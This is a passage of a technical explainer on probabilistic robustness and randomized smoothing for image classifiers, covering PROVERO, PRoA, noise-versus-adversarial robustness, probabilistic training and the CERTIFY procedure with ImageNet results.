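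Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 33 networks for handwritten digits, with 3,010 to 88,500 hidden units, and on five networks for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), with 15 to 50 million hidden units. ERAN, a deterministic verifier, ran out of time on all five ImageNet networks. On the digit networks, PROVERO used 27 times fewer samples than the Chernoff formula at θ = η = 1 percent, and 687 times fewer at θ = 0.01 percent and η = 0.1 percent. On the ImageNet networks, it used about 74 times fewer.

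The 687 is less impressive than it looks because the baseline is so loose. PROVERO averaged 80,424 samples in that setting, but an exact binomial calculation shows that drawing 10,600 perturbations and accepting up to four failures also meets both conditions. Since η is larger than θ here, PROVERO skips the tests that could end early with a "Yes", and a robust network has to go through all the others. The approach helps most when the true rate is far above the threshold.

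### When violations are too rare to see

If the true violation rate is one in ten billion, a tester would need about ten billion random draws to see one violation. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such rates with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely events.

Let s be the highest rival score minus the score of the original class, so that s ≥ 0 means a violation. The program draws a batch of perturbed images and sets a level that, say, a tenth of them reach. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until the batch is full again. Then it moves each copy around at random, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. The new batch gives the next level, and so on until the level reaches zero. The violation rate is the product of the shares:

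P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L₍K−1₎)

If the share at each of ten steps is one tenth, the shares multiply to one in ten billion, and a batch of a thousand images is enough to estimate each share quite well.

The method doesn't provide the second number. After the first step the images are no longer independent, because many descend from the same survivor and the random moves separate them only gradually, so the formulas for independent trials don't apply. The method may also miss a small, isolated region of violations entirely if no early sample comes near it.

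If the network has no violations, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and reports zero once its running estimate drops below a chosen minimum. Webb and colleagues point out that the final estimate would certainly have been below this minimum, but the true rate could still be above it. They describe the result as only "a statistical estimate" when the program finds no violation. Any violation it does find proves that the network isn't robust.

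Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use a verifier to help find rare violations. The verifier first marks every region that might contain violations, including some that contain none. Importance sampling then draws more often from the marked regions and corrects the estimate for the extra draws. Webb and colleagues avoid importance sampling because it works poorly when a network has many inputs.

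### Rotations, colours and blur

The counting argument works for any random change to an image, not only for noise in a norm ball. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) applies it to functional perturbations, which transform the image through a function with a few parameters. A slight rotation, which a camera on a bumpy road often produces, can change many pixels by a large amount, so a small norm ball may not contain the rotated image. PRoA draws the parameters for rotation, shift, scale, colour, brightness or blur at random. It uses a tolerated violation rate, which the experiments set at 5 percent, and a confidence of 1 − δ.

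PRoA doesn't fix the number of tests in advance. It continues until the result is clear, using a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds whenever the tester decides to stop. After n tests, the margin of error is

√((0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n)

PRoA certifies the image if the observed share of passes, minus this margin, is at least 95 percent. It needs more tests because it lets the tester stop without fixing n in advance. At 99.99 percent confidence, certification takes at least about 3,800 tests, while a zero-failure test with a fixed n needs 180. For a violation rate of 0.01 percent, PRoA would need about a billion tests instead of 92,099, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, even if no test fails. PRoA is practical for a violation rate of 5 percent, but not for rates as low as a 99.99 percent figure implies.

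PRoA used an average of about 2,400 to 10,000 samples per image on four large ImageNet networks. For an ordinarily trained network on small colour images, it certified 32.0 percent of 1,000 images against rotations of up to 35 degrees at 99.99 percent confidence. Raising the confidence until δ was 10⁻³⁰ lowered this only to 30.3 percent. These percentages may understate the network's robustness, because PRoA counts a test as failed if any class score moves by at least half the original lead, even when the prediction stays the same.

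### Drawing networks instead of perturbations

For a Bayesian neural network, the tester can sample the weights. Cardelli and colleagues use a deterministic verifier to check each sampled network against every allowed perturbation of the input. The share of networks that fail is their estimate of the probability of drawing a non-robust one. The two numbers are the estimate's margin of error and the confidence that the true probability lies within it.

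Each trial is now a full verification, so the sample size matters much more than when a trial is one run of a network. For a margin of one percentage point and 99 percent confidence, the Chernoff formula that Cardelli and colleagues use requires 26,492 networks. They switch to Massart's bounds when the probability is close enough to 0 or 1 that these need fewer networks. If no network fails, roughly 1,100 are enough. A buyer who only wants to know that at most 1 percent of networks are non-robust could use the zero-failure test, which takes 459 networks.

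Their program recalculates the required sample size after each network, but its confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. The true confidence may therefore be slightly lower than stated. To avoid this problem, PRoA uses an inequality that requires more samples.

*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) presents a method that, like that of Wicker and colleagues, needs no sampling. It searches for safe regions of weights more efficiently, which gives bounds up to 40 percent tighter than the previous best from such methods.

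### Samples inside a verifier

Sampling can also speed up a proof that covers every perturbation. The limits l and u that verifiers such as CROWN compute for each neuron are always valid but often far too wide, especially in deep layers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* describes PT-LiRPA, a method that runs random images from the ball through the network and records the lowest and highest value at each neuron. The verifier then uses these narrower ranges in its usual calculation.

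A sampled range can be too narrow because the sample may miss the extremes, and the verifier may then certify a network that isn't robust. PT-LiRPA therefore makes the verifier's soundness probabilistic, and the paper gives two guarantees for it.

The weaker guarantee is that, with confidence ψ, the linear bound holds for at least a share R of the images in the ball. For a single neuron, the paper uses the zero-failure formula, which again gives 92,099 samples when R and ψ are both 99.99 percent. That is enough for one end of the range, but covering both ends together takes about 117,600 samples. A whole network needs many more because the allowed errors must be divided among all its neurons.

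The stronger guarantee covers 100 percent of the perturbations in the ball with a confidence of 1 − 2mp, where m is the number of neurons and p is the allowed chance of error at each end of a neuron's range. Only the certifier's sample is random. PT-LiRPA obtains this guarantee by widening each range, extrapolating from the gap between the two most extreme values in the sample. This step assumes that the extremes follow a particular family of distributions, which can't be proved from the sample.

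The paper's toy example, a network with two inputs, shows that the extrapolation can fall short. The widened range for the output ended at 18.83, but the true maximum was 18.89. The full method still produced valid bounds because the linear approximation adds some slack.

On 24 TinyImageNet tasks from the 2022 verification competition, a leading worst-case verifier took 1,430 seconds and left six undecided. With PT-LiRPA, it decided all 24 in 426 seconds. The stated confidence is at least 99 percent, so the loss of certainty is up to 1 percent, although the text gives it as "0.01%". The true confidence may be lower than 99 percent when the verifier splits a task into cases, because it samples new ranges for each case and the formula 1 − 2mp counts the possible errors in only one set of ranges.

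### Guarantees for every pixel at once

A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". A 720 by 960 pixel street scene has 691,200 predictions, and a tester who certified them separately would have to divide the allowed failure probability by that number. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues avoid this division in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) by using conformal inference, which ranks past errors to set a limit on future ones.

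The method runs the network on up to 4,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and records the outputs. Any weighted average of these outputs counts as expected behaviour. The method then draws 8,000 new perturbations, finds the closest expected output for each, and gives each perturbation a single score for how far the real output departs from it. The second-highest score becomes the limit. Widening the range of expected outputs by this limit gives an interval for every class score at every pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest value for its original class is above the highest value for every other class.

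The perturbations and the calibration sample of 8,000 are random. Coverage is 99.9 percent, which is the share of random perturbations whose outputs stay within all the intervals, and confidence is 99.7 percent. The confidence comes from the same kind of counting as before. If more than 0.1 percent of perturbations exceeded the limit, the chance of seeing at most one of them among 8,000 would be below 0.3 percent.

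The method took an average of 18.3 minutes per image for a street-scene network with 12.5 million parameters, and 5.6 minutes for one that outlines lungs in X-rays. Reaching 99.99 percent coverage at the same confidence would take about ten times as many calibration samples. Hashemi and colleagues call the perturbed images "adversarial examples", but the coverage is a share of random draws from a distribution the tester chose.

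## Does a guarantee against random noise protect against an attacker?

A guarantee against random noise generally doesn't protect against an attacker. A network can keep its prediction in 99.99 percent of noise draws and still change it after a deliberate perturbation a hundred times smaller than the noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) showed that robustness to random noise is distinct from robustness to an attacker. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) explained the difference geometrically. It proved that the prediction for an image with many pixels can withstand random noise even when the image lies very close to the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes.

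### A flat boundary in many dimensions

Suppose a tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the stop-sign photograph, and the decision boundary nearby is flat. Then only one thing about the noise matters, which is how far it moves the image straight towards the boundary. This movement follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A bell curve exceeds 3.72 standard deviations 0.01 percent of the time, so if 0.01 percent of draws change the prediction, the boundary is 3.72σ away. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write this as

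d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the violation rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve (Φ⁻¹(0.0001) is −3.72).

The noise has a typical length of σ√n, far more than 3.72σ, because its squared length is the sum of n squared pixel changes that average σ² each. Almost all of that length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. An attacker can direct the whole perturbation straight towards the boundary.

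| Images | Pixel values (n) | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary | Share of the noise's length an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28σ | 3.72σ | 13 percent |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55σ | 3.72σ | 7 percent |
| ImageNet (224 by 224) | 150,528 | 388σ | 3.72σ | 1 percent |

Making violations rarer adds little protection against an attacker. At a violation rate of one in a billion, the flat boundary is 6σ away, which is under 2 percent of the noise's length on ImageNet. On MNIST, the noise is typically 28σ long, and for the boundary to be that far away, the violation rate would have to be around 10⁻¹⁷², too low for random testing to establish. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) likewise finds that even for an input that is highly susceptible to attack, a tester may need exponentially many random perturbations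 to expect a single misclassification.

### How close can the nearest error be?

Because real decision boundaries curve, the violation rate alone doesn't set a minimum distance from the original photograph to the nearest error. A thin spike of errors could reach almost to the photograph and still have so little volume that noise hardly ever lands in it. Every error could also lie outside a large sphere centred on the photograph. For an image of MNIST's size, about 0.01 percent of noise draws land more than 30.6σ away, so a violation rate of 0.01 percent is compatible with a nearest error at any distance from almost zero to 30.6σ.

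If 0.01 percent of noisy draws cause an error, at least half of all noisy images lie within 3.72σ of an error, whatever the network. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by the mathematician Christer Borell. It implies that, among all sets of errors with the same probability under the noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The sphere example is consistent with this limit. The photograph itself is 30.6σ from the nearest error, but a typical noisy copy has already moved 28σ outwards, so it is only about 2.6σ from an error.

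The inequality needs a violation rate that is at least some number, though, and a certificate states that the rate is *at most* some number. If the true rate is zero, nothing follows. So a 99.99 percent certificate doesn't prove that an easy attack exists; it just fails to rule one out. (Randomized smoothing does get a worst-case guarantee from this geometry, but for a majority vote over noisy copies and not for the network's own prediction.)

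### Noise errors and attacks on real networks

Ford and colleagues tested where real networks fall between the spike and the sphere, using several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1 percent of noisy copies cause an error. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in the harmful direction. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the flat-boundary formula predicts. The network that deviated most had been trained on adversarial examples, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

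One of their ImageNet examples is a photograph of a panda. When random noise with a typical length of 31.4 was added, the model labeled the image "miniature poodle" in 0.1 percent of draws. The formula gives an estimated distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could target any wrong class, it found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024, which is about a tenth of the poodle estimate and less than a thousandth of the noise's typical length.

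Ford and colleagues also attacked the noisy images, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was already close to the maximum that the isoperimetric inequality allows. Noisy images can therefore become much harder to attack only if the networks make far fewer errors in noise, which is difficult to achieve. At σ = 0.1, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise still had a violation rate of at least 0.1 percent, ten times the rate in the stop-sign example, on about 40 percent of test images.

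Conversely, a network trained to resist an attacker can still do poorly under random noise. A well-known MNIST network, trained to resist small ℓ∞ perturbations, classified 78.2 percent of digits correctly under heavy Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. The trained network seems to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. A worst-case guarantee covers random noise only if the noise stays inside the ball.

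### When nobody chooses the noise

The case for probabilistic robustness begins with the fact that many perturbations, such as camera sensor noise and compression artifacts, aren't chosen by an attacker to be as harmful as possible. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a survey of the field, argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary in such settings, especially for large models. It links worst-case robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability. Reliability engineers already work with failure rates. For the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, they estimate the probability of failure per demand and compare it with a nonzero acceptable limit.

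The worst-case answer may also be unavailable. On the digit networks that Baluta and colleagues tested, the deterministic verifier ERAN reached no conclusion for more than half of the images once the radius exceeded 0.05. PROVERO gave a "Yes" or "No" in over 95 percent of the cases ERAN left open. Someone deciding whether to deploy one of these networks is surely better off with a bound on the violation rate than with nothing.

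Such a bound does not protect against every weak attacker, however. Even someone who can only submit random noise can keep trying, and at a violation rate of 0.01 percent, about 6,900 attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

Even an attacker who can only submit random noise can keep trying. At a violation rate of 0.01 percent, about 6,900 attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

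The argument from benign noise also requires the tester to know what the noise looks like. Ford and colleagues report that an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise classified 57 percent of very noisy images correctly, but its accuracy was only 10 percent on a public version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files. No attacker was involved, and people can barely see the difference between the two versions.

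### Do noise tests predict attacks?

If decision boundaries were always flat, the radius at which noise begins to cause errors would be exactly proportional to the distance an attacker needs, so a noise test could at least rank images by how easy they are to attack. Baluta and colleagues tested a similar idea. They defined an image's "adversarial hardness" as the largest radius at which PROVERO still certifies a low violation rate, with the threshold and tolerance both set to 0.1 percent and the confidence set to 99 percent. They then compared this radius with the smallest perturbations found by two attacks, PGD and C&W (named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner).

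The average correlation over 38 networks was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It varied a lot between networks, from 0.58 to 0.98 for PGD and from 0.39 to 0.99 for C&W. The five large ImageNet networks were mostly in the lower part of these ranges. Each network's correlation was calculated from 25 images.

Baluta and colleagues caution that hardness is "technically different" from the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two can be highly correlated even if attacks need only 1 percent of the hardness radius, as long as that percentage is similar for every image. They also suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks, but the correlations are across images within one network. Experiments on training show that the ranking can reverse completely across networks.

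### Training against most perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that worst-case training sacrifices too much accuracy to handle a few rare perturbations. Their method lets a network fail on a small share ρ of the perturbations around each image. In practice, it draws random perturbations and trains the network to reduce its average loss (a measure of how wrong its scores are) on the worst of them.

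A network can do well on random noise and still have almost no resistance to an attacker. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, the method produced a network that was correct on at least 99 percent of perturbations for 88.55 percent of test images. A network trained on PGD attacks reached 82.32 percent on the same measure. Under a PGD attack, the first network's accuracy was 0.71 percent, slightly below an ordinary network's 1.25 percent, and the PGD-trained network's was 47.07 percent.

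Robey and colleagues also prove that, for two classes with Gaussian-distributed inputs and any fixed ρ above zero, the accuracy lost to their kind of robustness shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. Worst-case robustness still reduces accuracy in high dimensions. The flat boundary explains both results. In a ball of radius ε with 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off 0.01 percent of the volume is only about 0.067ε from the centre. The classifier loses little accuracy because it has to keep the boundary only about 7 percent as far from the input as a worst-case guarantee would require, but an attacker can then reach the boundary by changing the input by about 7 percent of ε.

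*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two aims across 229 networks and seven datasets. They conclude that training on attacks also improves robustness to noise, while training on noise does little to protect against attacks. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for one type of network, with uniform noise of radius 0.03. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

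| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correctly classified images with a violation rate of at most 1 percent | The same, as a share of all images | Accuracy under the C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| On random noise | 94.17% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.02% |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 49.18% |
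| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 47.39% |

The last column supports their conclusion about attacks. The "for free" claim is more doubtful, because PRBench leaves out images that a network misclassifies before anyone adds noise, and training on attacks produces more of those. When all images are counted, the network trained on random noise does best at this radius, with 89.4 percent against 82.2 percent for training on attacks, so someone who expects only mild random noise still has a reason to train on noise. At a radius of 0.12, four times larger, training on attacks does better whether or not those images are counted.

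The hybrid method looks for attacks in the middle of large regions of errors, since those regions contribute most to the violation rate. It keeps most of the resistance to attackers and loses less accuracy. However, each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for training on PGD attacks.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) also trains on adversarial examples but gives the strongest ones the least weight. Its theorem gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness by showing that the chance of an error under noise is at most the average loss under that noise divided by the smallest loss at any misclassified point. The weights correct for drawing harmful examples too often, so the method still optimizes average performance under random noise. The theorem gives no protection at the worst point, even though the method is called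 adversarial training.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that testers rarely know the true noise distribution. It defines robustness as the lowest probability of a correct prediction under any distribution in a set of admissible ones. This value is at least the worst-case robustness and at most the probabilistic robustness for any one distribution in the set. If the set includes every distribution in the ball, even those that always produce the same perturbation, this value equals worst-case robustness, because the least favourable distribution can then always produce the attacker's best perturbation.

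To estimate the value, they train a flexible noise generator to make the classifier fail as often as possible. The generator draws low-resolution noise from a mixture of several bell curves and enlarges it to the size of the image. For one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, the share of correct predictions was 97.21 percent under uniform noise, 76.29 percent under the learned noise, and zero under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. On a TinyImageNet network, the share was 95.17 percent under uniform noise and 53.20 percent under the learned noise. Uniform noise can evidently give a very optimistic estimate of robustness even where there is no attacker.

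However, the learned figure isn't a guaranteed minimum, because the search can miss worse distributions, as it did in the paper's own results. The CIFAR-10 network was correct 84.17 percent of the time when the generator could adapt the noise to each image, but 73.25 percent when it had to use the same distribution for every image. A generator that can adapt could also use the same distribution for every image, so 84.17 percent can't be the true minimum with adaptation. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a tool for assessors who face unknown background noise or unsophisticated random attacks, and say that it doesn't replace worst-case robustness. The assessor must still justify the set of admissible distributions, because even the true minimum can be too optimistic if the set leaves out the real noise.

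## How can random samples support a guarantee against every small perturbation?

Randomized smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee from random noise by replacing the network's prediction with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. A small perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount, and Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on how many votes such a shift can change.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

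The method starts with any base classifier f. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every pixel value:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The user picks the noise level σ in advance and keeps it the same for every image. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that g returns the same class for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

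R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If f returns "stop sign" for 99 percent of the noise and "speed limit" for the other 1 percent, the radius is about 2.33σ. The theorem also holds if a lower bound replaces pA and an upper bound replaces pB. These bounds are needed because nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network.

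The theorem assumes nothing about f. The network can have any size and design, and f can even be random itself.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The proof is short when there are only two classes. Suppose f returns "stop sign" for a share pA of the noisy copies of x, with pA above one half, and "speed limit" for the rest. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the noisy copies spread around x + δ instead, and g still answers "stop sign" as long as f returns it for more than half of them. The proof derives the lowest share that "stop sign" could have after the attack, across all f with this pA.

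The noisy copies before and after the attack form two overlapping clouds of the same shape. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one is

exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²))

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. It is low behind x and high ahead of it.

The worst-case f returns "stop sign" on a region that holds a share pA of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted cloud. This region consists of the points with the lowest ratio, which are the ones farthest back. It is therefore a half-space H, containing everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

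No region is worse for "stop sign" than H, because any region S that holds at least as much of the original cloud as H also holds at least as much of the shifted cloud. The part of S ahead of the boundary holds at least as much of the original cloud as the part of H that S leaves out, which lies behind the boundary. The same amount of original probability corresponds to more shifted probability ahead of the boundary than behind it, so S gains at least as much of the shifted cloud from the first part as it loses from the second. This is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful way to test a statistical hypothesis.

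The rest is a matter of distances. For H to hold a share pA of the original cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary, so the share of "stop sign" falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). The direction of δ makes no difference, because the cloud is round. With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −Φ⁻¹(pA), so this is the radius R in the theorem.

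For example, if σ is 0.25 and pA is 0.99, the radius is 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the share of "stop sign" votes from 99 percent to 87 percent at worst, so "stop sign" still wins.

With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how much another class's share can grow. In the worst case, that class's region is a half-space in the direction of δ, and its share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The predicted class keeps the largest share as long as ‖δ‖ is below R.

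The distance to the nearest error calculated from a flat boundary was only an estimate for the network f, but it is a guaranteed minimum for g because a flat boundary is g's worst case.

### How tight is the bound?

No formula that uses only pA and pB can guarantee a radius larger than R. For any perturbation longer than R, the half-space construction gives a base classifier that has exactly these probabilities and whose smoothed version changes its prediction.

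Earlier proofs guaranteed a smaller radius for the same smoothed classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as PixelDP and proved their guarantee using differential privacy, which limits how much a randomized output can depend on small changes to its input. Bai Li and colleagues (2018) then obtained a stronger bound from Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is about 0.56σ with the PixelDP formula, about 1.91σ with the Rényi formula, and 2.33σ with the tight bound.

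A particular g can still be robust at distances far greater than R. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the input is a single number. The base classifier returns "speed limit" between −t and t and "stop sign" everywhere else, and they choose t so that "stop sign" gets barely more than half of the noise around 0. When the input moves in either direction, less of the noise falls between −t and t, so the share for "stop sign" rises and g never changes its answer. The formula returns a radius close to zero because it uses only the near tie at 0.

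Something similar may happen with real networks. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) studied smoothing with noise spread evenly through a ball instead of Gaussian noise. They proved that for cone-shaped decision boundaries, the usual certificate falls further below the true robustness as the cone gets sharper, and that for sharp cones the gap can become extreme as the number of dimensions grows. Where the certificate is the best possible, the predicted class must become less likely as the noise widens, but on networks trained for CIFAR-10, it became more likely for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

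Testing f with several noise distributions can bring the certificate as close to the true robustness as desired. This doesn't change g, so its accuracy stays the same. However, the number of distributions the general construction needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes it impractical for images unless we know more about the decision boundary.

The worst-case argument also works for other kinds of noise, because the least favourable region always consists of the points with the lowest ratio. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to safety filters that read text and images together. Their certificate covers attacks that replace words and alter pixels at the same time.

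### CERTIFY, line by line

To use the theorem, one needs a lower bound on pA. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY gets it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and count the classes.
2. Take the most frequent class as a guess at g's prediction.
3. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns the guessed class.
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the probability of that class, with failure probability α.
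5. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The procedure assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up instead of estimating pB. This simplifies the theorem's formula to σΦ⁻¹(pA), but it can make CERTIFY abstain when the theorem would guarantee a radius. For example, if f returns "stop sign" for 40 percent of the noise and no other class for more than 10 percent, the theorem gives a radius of 0.51σ, but CERTIFY abstains because 40 percent is below one half. Cohen and colleagues accept this because in practice a single runner-up usually gets most of the remaining probability.

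The two sets of samples must be separate because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only for a class chosen before the count. Suppose f returns "stop sign" and "speed limit" with probability exactly one half each under the noise, so neither class should be certified. If "stop sign" was chosen before the count, CERTIFY issues a false certificate at most 0.1 percent of the time. If CERTIFY instead chose whichever class was ahead in the same 100,000 copies, a large enough excess of either class would produce a false certificate, and the risk would double.

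The procedure stays sound even if step 2 guesses the wrong class. The guessed class then has a true probability of at most one half, so the bound in step 4 will almost always be below one half and CERTIFY will abstain. This is why 100 copies are enough for the guess.

The table gives the results for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Votes for the guessed class, out of 100,000 | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
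|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.499 | None (abstains) |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

The radius grows fastest as the vote nears unanimity. Going from 99,000 votes to a unanimous result adds 0.38, more than going from 60,000 to 90,000. A unanimous vote gives the maximum radius, which is 0.95 at these settings. CERTIFY would return 0.95 even if f returned "stop sign" for every possible image, so that g could never change. A radius above 0.95 requires more samples or a higher σ.

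### What the 99.9 percent applies to

If pA were known exactly, the certificate would hold with certainty. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as converting a probabilistic separation of classes under noise into a deterministic guarantee over an ℓ2 ball. The only uncertainty comes from using samples to estimate pA. The lower bound on pA is valid with probability at least 99.9 percent, and when it is valid, the theorem covers every perturbation in the ball.

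An attacker can't raise the 0.1 percent chance that the bound is invalid by searching for a better perturbation, because CERTIFY draws its noise around the original image and the bound's validity doesn't depend on what the attacker does afterwards. If the bound is valid, no perturbation inside the radius changes the smoothed classifier's prediction, but if it is invalid, the stated radius may be too large.

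For 99,000 votes, the lower bound of 98.9 percent describes the noisy copies and is used only to calculate the radius. It does not mean that 1.1 percent of perturbations inside the radius are harmful.

The guarantee also applies only to g, not to the original network f. If an engineer certifies g's prediction on the stop-sign photograph but installs f in the car, running it once on each camera image, the certificate doesn't apply. f may well have an adversarial example very close to the photograph. To benefit from the certificate, the car must run f on many noisy copies of each image and take the vote. This only estimates g's prediction from a sample, so the car's prediction has a separate probability of being wrong about g's.

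### What the base classifier has to do

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. For an ImageNet photograph and σ = 0.25, the noise typically has a length of 97, about 170 times the radius of 0.57. Ordinary networks never see images this noisy in training and tend to misclassify them. A smoothed classifier built on such a network is often wrong, or too close to a tie to certify anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with the same level of noise they used for the vote.

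A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, g classified 67 percent of unaltered images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57 percent at σ = 0.5 and 44 percent at σ = 1.0.

Larger images tolerate more noise. If f first averages each block of four pixels into one, the noise in the averages has half the original standard deviation. Doubling an image's width and height therefore allows twice the σ and gives twice the certified radius. But changing every pixel by a given amount also produces a perturbation twice as long in the larger image, so the doubled radius doesn't cover a larger uniform change per pixel.

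### From 49 to 74 percent on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet test images. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card. PixelDP had reached 16 percent at the same radius, and no other kind of certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

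Since the theorem holds for any base classifier f, later work has mostly looked for ones that classify noisy images more accurately. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treated the two together as f. Their denoiser is a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. They find the training noise level that matches σ, run the model for one step at that level, and classify the cleaned-up image. Generating a picture normally takes many steps, but here a single step was faster and gave more accurate classifications. They suspect that further steps destroy information, since each one adds a little new noise.

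This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71.1 percent without new training. Without smoothing, the classifier was right on 88.6 percent of ordinary test images. Smoothing lowered this to 82.8 percent, and requiring a certificate at radius 0.5 removed about 12 more points.

Denoising in a single step sometimes misestimates the noise and produces an image quite unlike the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on such failures. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. In their ImageNet tests, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62 percent without fine-tuning, 68 percent with fine-tuning on ordinary random noise, and 74 percent with their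 method. Their classifier has 87 million parameters and the one Carlini and colleagues used has 305 million, which may explain why 62 percent is well below the 71.1 percent for Carlini and colleagues.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) cut the computing time by using a single network. They first train it to represent an image the same way at different noise levels, and then to classify the noisy versions directly. Their largest model certifies an image from 100,000 noisy copies in 1 minute 41 seconds. In their tests, the method of Carlini and colleagues took 3 minutes 52 seconds with only 10,000 copies. A smaller version takes 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and reaches 62.6 percent at radius 0.5.

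The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius. The value at radius 0 is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

| Source | Test images | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
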